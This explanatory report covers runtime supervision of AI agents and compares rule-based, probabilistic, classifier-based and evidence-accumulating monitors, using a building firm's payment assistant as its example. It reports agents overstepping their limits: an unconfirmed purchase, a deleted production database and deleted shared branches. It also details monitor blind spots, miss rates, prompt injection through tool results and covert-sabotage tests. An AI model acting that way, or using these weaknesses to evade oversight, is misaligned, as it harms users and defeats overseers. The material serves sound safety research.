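# Runtime supervision of autonomous AI agents: does it make them more reliable and more trusted?

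## What is a runtime supervisor, and what is it supposed to achieve?

A runtime supervisor is a separate process that watches an AI agent while it works and can warn, pause, block or correct it. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that change things outside the conversation, for example by moving money, deleting files or sending messages. People add a supervisor in the hope that the agent will do less damage and that customers, managers or regulators will trust it, but these two effects need different evidence.

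### The agent loop

Agents built on language models run the same basic loop, which InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A program passes the user's request to the model, which produces either a reply or a tool call, a piece of structured text naming a tool and what to do with it. The model often writes out some reasoning first. If the model calls a tool, the program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. The loop ends when the model replies instead of calling a tool. The ordered record of the run, from the request to the last result, is called its trajectory.

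Supervision is possible because the model only produces text, and ordinary software acts on that text to access the bank or the mailbox.

A small building firm might connect an AI assistant to its mailbox and bank account to read incoming mail, pay bills, and write to suppliers and customers. The owner asks the assistant to pay whatever is due and answer anyone who is waiting. It finds an invoice for £1,840 from a timber merchant, looks up the order, pays, and sends a confirmation. But it might also pay the same invoice again when the merchant sends a reminder, pay an invoice with a new account number that nobody at the firm has confirmed, or quote one customer's contract to another who asks about prices. Each of these mistakes would be a payment or an email, which are types of action the firm has authorised.

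A supervisor can act at several points in this loop. It can check the request before any work starts, or the model's reasoning if the developer exposes it. It can hold each tool call before it reaches the tool, while the £1,840 is still in the account. It can inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, which matters for an assistant that receives email from strangers. It can also review the trajectory after a step, then undo the step or stop the run. Acting afterwards works well enough for a calendar entry, less well for a payment, and not at all for a letter the customer has already opened.

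Wherever it is placed, a supervisor has a monitor, which judges whether something is wrong, and an intervention, which is the response to that judgment. The intervention can be useless even when the monitor is right, for example when nobody reads a correct warning in time to act on it.

Pre-release testing and training serve some of the same purposes as a supervisor. Testing shows how often the assistant pays the wrong account in a few hundred staged inboxes, but the developer has to infer from these how it will handle this Friday's inbox. That inference is sometimes wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that looked capable in internal assessments but failed in use, including OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against its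 instructions. Training the agent to behave better changes its tendencies, whereas a supervisor responds to the resulting actions without changing those tendencies.

Fixed permissions are more like supervision. If the bank refuses any payment above £2,000, the limit operates while the agent runs. But whoever set the limit knew nothing about this particular run, so the bank will pay the duplicate £1,840 invoice as readily as the original. A supervisor can take into account that the same invoice number came up eleven steps ago. The boundary between permissions and supervision is not sharp, since a rule against paying one invoice number twice falls roughly on it, but its exact position matters little. The distinction between supervision and logging matters more. A supervisor needs a record of the run, but if no person or program reads that record in time to respond, the firm has evidence of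 what happened but is not supervising the agent.

### Older forms of the idea

Computer security, software engineering and control engineering each developed a version of the runtime supervisor long before language models existed. Each version relies on assumptions, most of which do not hold for AI agents.

The security version goes back to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, concluded that the systems then on sale could not withstand a malicious insider, because their designers had planned only for accidents. The study popularized the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to read, write or run something against an access policy. No attempt may bypass the monitor, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be possible to analyze and test it completely.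 Anderson also blamed much of the trouble on the lack of models that could turn security requirements into technical specifications.

Two of those demands carry over to agents fairly well. If the building firm routes every tool call through one gateway that the assistant cannot reconfigure, no call bypasses the gateway and it is hard to tamper with. The policy is harder to carry over. A reference monitor checks whether a user may perform an operation on an object, and the assistant's operations are nearly always permitted, since writing to customers is its job. But a letter may be wrong because of one sentence in its third paragraph. A monitor that can interpret that sentence will probably be a language model, which would not meet the demand for complete analysis.

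Runtime verification, named after a 2001 workshop, checks whole sequences of events. An engineer writes a property in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a monitor, often a small state machine. The running program sends its events to the monitor, which reports a violation when the sequence breaks the property. A standard example is that a Java program must check that a list has another element before it retrieves it. Some of the assistant's tasks can be checked with properties like these, such as "no payment without an earlier lookup of the matching order" and "no two payments on one invoice number", which would catch the duplicate. It is far from clear how to write "answer politely and don't commit us to anything" as a formula.

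Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, nevertheless recommends runtime verification for language models. The models are opaque and stochastic, and they change with each update, so proving them correct before deployment is impractical, but their outputs can still be checked. Ferrando also observes that industrial requirements are overwhelmingly written in natural language, and that translating them into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen before or after what, is laborious and error-prone. Ferrando proposes letting language models draft the formal properties and validating the drafts before anyone relies on them. This is a vision paper without an experiment, and the proposal seems to leave the hard case unsolved, because somebody still has to judge whether the drafted formula captures "don't commit us to anything".

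Control engineers could offer the strongest guarantees, and they needed the most exact specification. Their Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple safety controller, and a monitor that switches between the two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In the version that *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes for industrial process control, engineers certify the safety controller and the switch in advance and leave the complex controller uncertified.

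A system of this kind has saved at least one pilot's life. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was the pilot. Part of the appeal of such a system is that its guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers need not repeat the proof when they replace that controller. A guarantee of this kind would be useful to anyone supervising a language model.

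It rests, however, on an exact definition of "safe". Hobbs and colleagues describe the system by a state *x*, a list of quantities such as position and speed, and write each safety requirement as an inequality φ(*x*) ≥ 0. A state can satisfy the inequality even when a violation is unavoidable, as when a car is two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. So they define a smaller safe set, the states from which the available controls can keep the inequality true forever. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, approaching at speed *v* with a maximum deceleration of one unit, the condition is *v*² ≤ 2*d*. The monitor has to hand over to the brakes before *v*² exceeds 2*d*.

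This is hard to write down for the assistant. Its state would have to include what the firm owes, what each customer may know, and how the recipient of a letter will take it. Nobody can measure most of that, and no equation predicts it. Even for aircraft, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, the guarantee lapses when the real system departs significantly from the model. The assistant also has no equivalent of the safety controller that can level a jet's wings and climb. If a supervisor stops the assistant halfway through the inbox, some suppliers have been paid and others are still waiting, and whether that is better than letting it finish depends on the firm.

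Rabanser and colleagues treat it as an open question whether small verifiable checks around an unverifiable agent give meaningful guarantees. Such checks plausibly do for duplicate invoices, but checking the wording of letters requires judgment, and the obvious candidate to provide it is another agent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that such a monitor inherits the reliability limitations of the agents it supervises, creating a potential regress in which the monitor needs its own monitor. Rule-based monitors avoid the regress but cover few of the failures that nobody foresaw.

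### What it means for an agent to be reliable

Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents do not yet fit this definition. It is unclear what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. The demands on an agent follow no fixed distribution, and its operating conditions keep shifting as the software and data around it change. Instead of a single probability, they use twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability, which they found recurring in the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

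*Consistency* is the degree to which the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The metric for outcomes takes the share *p* of successful attempts at each task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. Suppose one assistant succeeds on 60% of its attempts at every task, while another always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 0.04 and the second scores 1. The second is tolerable because its owner can learn which tasks to do herself. Other metrics measure how stable the agent's sequence of actions and its costs are.

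*Robustness* compares the agent's normal accuracy with its accuracy under some disturbance, such as a tool that times out, a date in a new format, or a reworded instruction. *Predictability* measures how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Its summary measure is one minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. *Safety* combines how often the agent breaks a constraint with how severe the breaches are. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look excellent on average.

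The study tested 15 models, released over about two years, on general-assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. The newest models broke constraints less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a concern for an assistant that pays bills. The customer-service set had only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the detailed results are less certain. A larger limit is that the study covers natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, which matter for an assistant that reads mail from strangers. For such an assistant, reliability has to mean how consistently it does what it should, and avoids what it should not do, under stated conditions that may include hostile mail.

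A supervisor can improve one of these dimensions while worsening another. One that blocks every payment to a new account will probably prevent some expensive mistakes, but it will also leave honest new suppliers unpaid. A claim that a supervisor made an agent more reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which dimension improved.

### Reliability and trust

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the agent, and it can change even when the agent does not. Arguments for supervision often fail to distinguish three claims: that supervision improves the agent's behaviour, that it makes people trust the agent more, and that the added trust is deserved. Researchers can assess behaviour by comparing runs with and without the supervisor, and trust by using questionnaires and records of what people are willing to delegate to the agent. To find out whether the added trust is deserved,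 they have to measure both in the same setting and see whether they change together.

Reliability and trust need not go together, as pilots' reactions to Auto GCAS illustrate. According to Hobbs and colleagues, test pilots trusted the system more when they knew that it was 98% reliable, as they should. But they also trusted it more when they could switch it off, although a system that is off prevents no crashes. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off, even though one false alarm is little evidence of whether the system will work when a crash is imminent. The designers took such reactions seriously enough to rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" among the requirements. They had good reason to, since pilots who switch the system off lose its protection.

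Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability. False assurance is confidence beyond what the supervision delivers, and it can arise even when the supervisor works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the building firm's assistant gets ten payments in a thousand wrong. The owner checks all thousand and catches seven errors, so three bad payments go out. She then installs a supervisor that halves the errors to five. Reassured, she checks only one payment in ten, as carefully as before, and catches about a third of an error on average. Between four and five bad payments now go out, up from three before she installed the supervisor.

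## How does a runtime supervisor decide when to step in?

A runtime supervisor steps in when its monitor flags a problem. Some designers write rules in advance for what the monitor should flag. Others estimate the chance of trouble from records of earlier runs, have a second language model decide, or add up small signs of trouble over many steps. Designers also have to decide what information the monitor receives, when it checks for problems, and what the supervisor may do after a flag.

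### Four design choices

The model proposes actions, and the software around it decides whether they take place. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build a program for running agents around that separation. They don't claim a formal guarantee of safety, but the threats they list show why one kind of check is unlikely to be enough. An agent might change files outside its task, which calls for limits on its permissions. It might read a document with hidden instructions, which calls for a rule that text it reads can't authorize actions. It might also try to delete something irreversibly, which calls for confirmation first.

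A monitor doesn't always benefit from more information, because some of it can come from the people or programs that the supervisor exists to guard against. The monitor for the building firm's assistant could receive the owner's request, the assistant's written reasoning, its tool calls, their results, and facts the supervisor looks up itself, such as the account number in the firm's supplier records. But a fraudster may have written the invoice, and the reasoning comes from the agent whose judgment is in question. If the monitor is itself a language model, either text can mislead it.

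A supervisor that judges later has more information but can prevent less. Before a payment, it has to judge without knowing how the payment will turn out. After the whole run, it can compare all the assistant's actions with the full inbox and notice that one supplier was paid twice and another not at all, but by then it can only help with repairs and with the next run.

How a monitor judges the assistant's actions and what it may do in response depend on each other, because a monitor whose alarms are more disruptive needs to be more accurate. Frequent false alarms may be tolerable if each one only adds a note for the owner to read that evening, but they would make the monitor useless if each one stopped the assistant halfway through the inbox.

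### Written rules

The simplest way to decide is to say in advance which actions need attention. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small programming language for this purpose. A rule in the language has a trigger, which is the event that starts the check; a list of conditions, all of which must hold; and an enforcement, which is the supervisor's response. One of their examples makes the user confirm any transfer of money to somebody outside the family. With the condition changed to suit the building firm, it reads:

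```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_known_account
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose the assistant proposes to pay £1,840 to an account the firm has never used. The program running the agent pauses before making the call, and the supervisor finds every rule with the trigger *Transfer*. It then evaluates *is_known_account*, a short function that takes the owner's request and the trajectory so far and returns true or false. Here it returns false, so the condition holds and the owner gets an approval request on her screen. If she approves, the payment goes ahead. If she refuses, the run ends under the language's formal definition, and the rest of the inbox goes unanswered.

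The supervisor can enforce a rule in three other ways. It can stop the run without asking anyone, or carry out an action that the rule's author chose beforehand, such as looking up the supplier's record. It can also tell the agent which rule it broke and let it plan a correction. The last option is the most flexible, but it relies on the model that caused the problem to fix it.

Wang and colleagues attached the language to LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. Their supervisor can intervene before an action, after the action has produced a result, and when the agent declares its task finished. Intervening at the finish suits a rule such as "do not finish while a supplier with a due invoice is unpaid", which no single tool call could violate.

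A rule like this is easy to read, but its decisions depend almost entirely on the condition. Somebody has to write *is_known_account*, and it will be only as good as the supplier list it checks. Catching the duplicate invoice is no harder, since a function can search the trajectory for an earlier payment with the same number. For letters, Wang and colleagues suggest a condition called *contains_sensitive_info* to detect messages that disclose private details. A function can recognise text that looks like a password, but it is much less clear how it would recognise that a friendly sentence about prices reveals another customer's contract.

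Conditions also tend to test an action's form rather than its effect, which is what matters. In one category of tests on a coding agent, the rule flagged 24 scripts for unpacking stored data in a way that can be dangerous. The researchers inspected the scripts, found the data harmless, and let all 24 run.

A language model can draft rules for people to review. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write them from a description of each agent, its tools and some examples. For a household robot, 95.56% of the alarms raised by the drafted rules were correct (precision), and the rules caught 70.96% of hazards (recall). A reviewer can probably spot a bad rule by reading it, but a missing rule is harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of the hazard first.

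The checks take milliseconds. The owner may take all afternoon to answer, but that delay comes from the intervention and would be the same with any monitor.

### Prediction from earlier runs

The transfer rule fires just before the money leaves, which is soon enough for a payment. Some dangers build up over time, though, and by the last moment there may be no good action left. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and then goes to help with the groceries. For safety, it must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that fires when the ten minutes are up can't prevent the violation, so the paper's supervisor estimates during those minutes whether the robot will get back in time.

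It does so with a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between a limited number of states and the chance of each move depends only on the present state. The designer chooses a set of yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on or whether the robot is in the kitchen. The answers, written as a string of ones and zeros, are the abstract state. The model leaves out everything else about the kitchen. An expert also marks which states are unsafe and rules out impossible combinations of answers and impossible moves between states.

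The supervisor then learns the probabilities by counting. In the stove example, the recorded runs contain 184 moves out of the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", and 31 of them lead to "stove on, robot in the kitchen", so the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 17%. Rare moves may never occur in the records, so the method adds a small constant to the count of every move that the expert considers possible. Without this constant, the model would assign zero probability to any accident missing from the records.

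The requirement itself is that on every possible future path the system never enters an unsafe state. Applied strictly, it would condemn almost any agent based on a language model, since some unlikely path nearly always leads to trouble. ProbGuard instead computes how probable the safe paths are. Write *h*(*s*) for the probability of staying safe from state *s*. It is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 in a state where the task has ended safely. Everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

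*h*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*) × *h*(*s*′)

The supervisor intervenes when *h*(*s*) falls below a threshold that the user has chosen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the building firm's records show what its assistant does with invoices that have a changed account number. After opening one, it asks the owner about the change in 70% of cases and drafts a payment in the other 30%. After drafting, it sends the payment in 60% of cases and goes back to ask the owner in 40%. Sending money to an unconfirmed account is unsafe, and asking the owner is safe. Once the assistant has drafted a payment, the probability of staying safe is 0.4. When it has only opened the invoice, the probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82.

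With a threshold of 0.5, the supervisor waits for the draft, but with a threshold of 0.9 it intervenes as soon as the assistant opens the invoice, although 82% of those runs would have ended well without it. Earlier warning here means more false alarms. ProbGuard's driving tests showed the same tradeoff, with warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter ones. When the supervisor intervenes, it can prompt the agent again or halt it.

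The method depends on well-chosen abstract states. Because the chain ignores how the system reached its present state, any relevant history has to be captured by one of the yes-or-no questions. Without the question "has the firm already paid this invoice?", a duplicate payment looks the same as an ordinary one. The counts also describe the agent that produced the records. ProbGuard analyses how many runs the model needs before its probabilities are close to the true ones, but that analysis presumably helps little after the firm switches to a new assistant that behaves differently.

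The researchers report a runtime delay of less than 50 milliseconds for household agents, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to write its next step. The delay for driving is about 100 milliseconds, which is probably acceptable if the warning comes seconds in advance.

### A second model as reviewer

Both methods need someone to turn the concern into a condition or a set of states. A second language model can instead work from a description of the concern in ordinary words. The best-documented example in wide use is the permission classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine.

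Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or change to a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, and many stopped reading them closely. Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier, which at that time ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch agents that go further than the user wanted or misunderstand how much an action will affect. In one incident, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, and it also deleted branches on the shared server.

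Most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that the user's settings allow, though auto mode suspends settings that would permit almost any command. Edits to files inside the project also go through, because the programmer can review and reverse them later. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

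For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into approval, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It removes the tool results because they can contain hostile text from web pages and files. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning when one looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

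Leaving out the agent's prose and the tool results is partly a precaution, but it also improved the performance of Anthropic's classifier on real examples of overreach. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the inputs Anthropic chose, if an agent cancels a job by a number that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

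This kind of reviewer would catch the building firm's duplicate payment more easily than the changed account number. Both payments would appear among the tool calls with the same invoice number, but the classifier has neither the invoice nor the supplier's record to check the account number against. Letting the supervisor fetch the record itself, without going through the assistant, would fix this, and Anthropic has since moved in that direction. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier also receives the state of the user's repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether an upload's destination is public or private.

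The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage gives a single yes or no, with the instruction to block when in doubt. Only if it says "block" does a slower stage reason through the case, checking the action against more than twenty rules on what to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user authorised. Both stages use the same input except for the last instruction, so the slower one can reuse most of the computation. Anthropic published these error rates:

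| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Acceptable actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent overreaching | 52 | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On ordinary work, the second stage cuts the number of blocked actions from about 850 to about 40. But it also raises the share of real overreach that gets through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is the most relevant figure for the assistant and the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample was not quite random, because it included only overreach that an employee had refused at the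 time or somebody had flagged later, and so left out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for an action that the words did not cover. This kind of mistake is worrying for the building firm, whose owner told the assistant to "pay whatever is due". She meant the ordinary bills, but a classifier could treat her words as permission to pay a bill to a new account, or to pay one that she was disputing.

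When the system blocks an action, it lets the run continue, gives the agent a reason, and tells it to look for a safer route without trying to get around the boundary. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the system asks the user how to proceed, or stops if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one extra attempt, which makes a strict classifier tolerable.

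In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers and published a comparison with human approval. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers worked in a prepared environment where a wrong approval could not damage anything of theirs, but the difference is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

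Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attack the classifier with artificial cases. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

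*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, reports less favourable figures for tasks that made clear what the user wanted but deliberately left unclear how much the user had permitted. The test covered 128 scenarios and 253 actions, according to BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Some of the excessive actions it let through never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions that did, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

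These results do not refute the 17%, which came from real use, where most permissions are probably clearer. Another Claude model also made the judgments, although people verified them. But the researchers focused their test on consent, where Anthropic had found most of its misses. A reviewer of this kind therefore seems good at recognising a dangerous command but much worse at telling whether the user agreed to it.

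### Accumulated evidence

Each method so far can act on a single payment, state or command. But some runs go wrong even though no single step justifies an alarm. For example, the assistant searches for an order, fails to find it, searches again, drafts a letter to the supplier, deletes it, and searches once more. A monitor that raised an alarm for every failed search would interrupt many runs that were about to succeed.

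Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, treat this as a problem of accumulating evidence. Their method, LeBet, starts with a monitor that gives one answer per step, *X*ₜ, which is 1 if the step looks suspicious and 0 if it does not. A simple monitor of this kind might fire, meaning that it gives a 1, when the agent repeats an earlier action and the action fails. The method keeps a running total, *E*, which starts at 1 and changes after every step:

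*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ × exp(*λX*ₜ) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ exp(*λ*))

Here *p*₀ is a reference level, roughly how often the monitor may fire in a run that needs no help. The stake, *λ*, sets how strongly each step changes the total, *E*. The supervisor intervenes when *E* reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is a small number the designer picks.

If *p*₀ = 0.2, exp(*λ*) = 4 and *α* = 0.05, the denominator is 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. A step on which the monitor fires multiplies the total by 4/1.6 = 2.5, and a step on which it doesn't fire multiplies the total by 1/1.6 = 0.625. Three firings in a row bring the total from 1 to about 15.6, and a fourth brings it to about 39, past the threshold of 1/0.05 = 20. The total builds up from the first step, but the supervisor cannot intervene until the monitoring window set by the designer opens.

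With the same numbers, suppose the assistant reads an invoice without trouble, fails twice to find the matching order, succeeds in opening the supplier's record, and then fails three more times. The total starts at 1 and, after each step, becomes 0.63, 1.56, 3.91, 2.44, 6.10, 15.26 and 38.15. If the window is open, the supervisor intervenes on the seventh step. If the assistant had found the order on the sixth step and carried on normally, the total would have dropped below 4 and kept falling.

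The formula tracks the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at every step that the monitor will fire more often than *p*₀. If it fires on exactly 20% of steps, the gambler's money changes by an average factor of 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the bet is fair. Someone who makes fair bets without borrowing has at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20. A total of 20 is therefore good evidence that the monitor is firing more often than it would in a healthy run. A plain count of suspicious steps doesn't provide such evidence, because it will pass any fixed limit in a long enough run.

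But the false alarm rate can exceed *α*, because some healthy runs make the monitor fire more often than the reference level, and for them the bet is no longer fair. If those runs make up a share *ε*₀ of all healthy runs, the basic limit on unnecessary interventions is *α* + *ε*₀. In their test on a coding agent, Chen and colleagues set *α* at 0.01 and allowed an *ε*₀ of 0.1 when choosing the monitor, so the basic limit was 0.11. The guarantee for a monitor learned from data needs further allowances and assumes that future runs resemble earlier ones of the same kind.

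The test used a much more elaborate monitor than "repeated and failed". A language model proposed conditions, and the researchers varied them to expand the set to 5,356. A program then searched for a combination that fired more often in failed runs than in successful ones, using 180 recorded runs. The resulting monitor has seven rules joined by "or". One fires when at least eight repeated actions have failed in the last fifty steps, and another fires when the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps ago. Because such conditions are also common in healthy runs, the researchers set the reference level at 0.78.

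With that reference and their stake of about 0.328, each firing multiplies the total by about 1.07, while each quiet step multiplies it by about 0.77, enough to cancel four firings. The threshold was 100, and the window ran from step 50 to step 500. Even if the monitor fires on every step, the total does not pass the threshold until step 73. This caution may suit a coding agent that works for hundreds of steps, but the building firm's assistant would probably have finished the inbox by then. The firm would need a larger stake or a monitor that stays quiet in most healthy runs.

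Two of the published cases show how much the supervisor's decision still depends on the monitor. In one, the agent kept attempting an edit that could not work, and in the other it was on its way to a correct solution. The monitor fired on every step in both, so the totals were identical and the supervisor stopped both runs at step 73. No way of adding up that evidence could have distinguished the two runs.

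LeBet determines when to intervene, but not what to do next. Chen and colleagues suggest ending the run and returning the best result so far, moving the work to a cheaper or more capable model, or requiring the agent to try something different. In their test, the supervisor only stopped the run, which mostly saved computing costs. Their guarantees cover false and missed interventions, but not whether the chosen response improves the outcome.

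### Choosing between them

The four designs differ in what preparation they need, what they cost to run, and how to tell whether they work.

| | AgentSpec | ProbGuard | Auto mode's classifier | LeBet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Rules and the code for their conditions | Yes-or-no questions, a definition of "unsafe", recorded runs | Instructions in ordinary language | Possible conditions, and recorded runs marked as needing help or not |
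| Best suited to | Single actions that somebody can name in advance | Dangers that approach through recognisable states | Actions whose acceptability depends on the user's wishes | Runs that go wrong gradually |
| Delay | Milliseconds per check | Under 50 ms for household agents, about 100 ms for driving | One or two calls to a language model | Very little per step, but many steps before it can act |
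| Running cost | Very low | Low | Extra model use for every action it judges | Very low |
| How to check it | Read the rules and test the conditions | Compare its predictions with new runs | Measure its errors on samples | Verify the formula and test the monitor on new runs |

A language model is the most flexible of these monitors and the hardest to check. The owner could tell it not to let the assistant commit the firm to anything, and it would judge every letter. She could estimate its error rate from a sample, but she could not predict its individual mistakes by reading the model, as she nearly can with the transfer rule. But that rule doesn't cover letters, and the more open-ended the assistant's work becomes, the more of it will fall outside any rules she has written.

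LeBet and ProbGuard fall between these extremes. Their calculations are exact, and Chen and colleagues had a computer check their proofs. But the calculations are exact only once the conditions or states have been chosen. A reader can follow each of LeBet's seven learned rules but may still struggle to say why together they should indicate that a run is failing.

How much delay matters depends on the agent. Ferrando notes that querying a language model may take too long for driving or medical robots, and suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance. He would also keep the final enforcement formal and have the system discard any language model prediction that cannot be verified. A three-second delay in sending a letter does no harm, so the building firm has much less reason to give up the flexible reviewer.

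The firm can also combine the designs, as auto mode already does to some extent. Fixed rules let harmless actions through before the classifier runs, and the limits of three refusals in a row and twenty in a session are a rough way of accumulating evidence. These limits lack LeBet's guarantee but are easy to understand. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing acceptable work would take about 5,000 judged actions, on average, to collect twenty refusals. Three in a row could come sooner than that rate suggests, because an agent is likely to try something similar after a false alarm.

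The firm would do well to check payments against exact rules first: no second payment on one invoice number, and no payment to a new account until the owner has confirmed it. These checks take almost no effort to run, and a reviewer should not be able to overrule them. Anthropic has added a similar category to auto mode for actions the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending secrets outside. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. No such rule protects the letters, so the firm would have to rely on a reviewer to judge what the owner has agreed to. Evidence from Claude Code suggests this is the judgment such a reviewer most often gets wrong.

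## How is a monitor's ability to detect problems measured?

A monitor can miss a bad action or flag an acceptable one, and researchers measure these errors separately. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad actions that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. Either rate is easy to make perfect on its own, because a monitor can catch every bad action by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

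### Scores and thresholds

Many monitors produce a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which a run is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. This is the chance that a randomly picked bad run scores higher than a randomly picked good one. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every bad run above every good run has an AUROC of 1.

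Suppose a monitor gives three bad runs of the building firm's assistant scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives four good runs 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a bad run with a good one, and the bad run scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. But if the owner wants no false alarms, she has to set the threshold above 0.5, and then the monitor catches at most two of the three bad runs.

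The AUROC doesn't show this because it covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of her good runs. *RSI Control* (2026), which tested whether AI agents can covertly sabotage AI development, reports AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 for monitors that caught only 56–81% of successful attacks at a 2% false alarm rate. The catch rate at a given false alarm rate is more useful than the AUROC for deciding whether to install a monitor.

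### Single actions and whole runs

The same monitor can look good or bad depending on whether researchers count actions or runs, because false alarms add up over a run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of acceptable actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 50 acceptable actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Under the same assumption, even the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of sessions with 100 judged actions.

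A monitor is also more likely to catch a bad run if the run contains several bad actions. If there are three and the monitor has a 70% chance of catching each one independently, it has a 1 − 0.3³ chance of catching at least one, or about 97%. The real figure is probably lower, because a monitor that misses the first action will often miss the next two for the same reason.

Anthropic published scores of both kinds in its April 2026 risk update for its Claude Mythos Preview model. A monitor that reads the model's output, including its reasoning, flagged 72% of artificial single-output examples. On two sets of whole conversations, it flagged 96% and 97%. The conversations also came from a different source, so their length may not explain the whole difference, but quoting only one of these figures would give a misleading impression of the monitor.

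A score per run can also make a monitor look more useful than it is. If the assistant makes three fraudulent payments and the monitor raises an alarm at the third, the run counts as detected, even though the first two payments have already gone through. Researchers therefore also measure the delay, in minutes or steps, between the bad action and the alarm.

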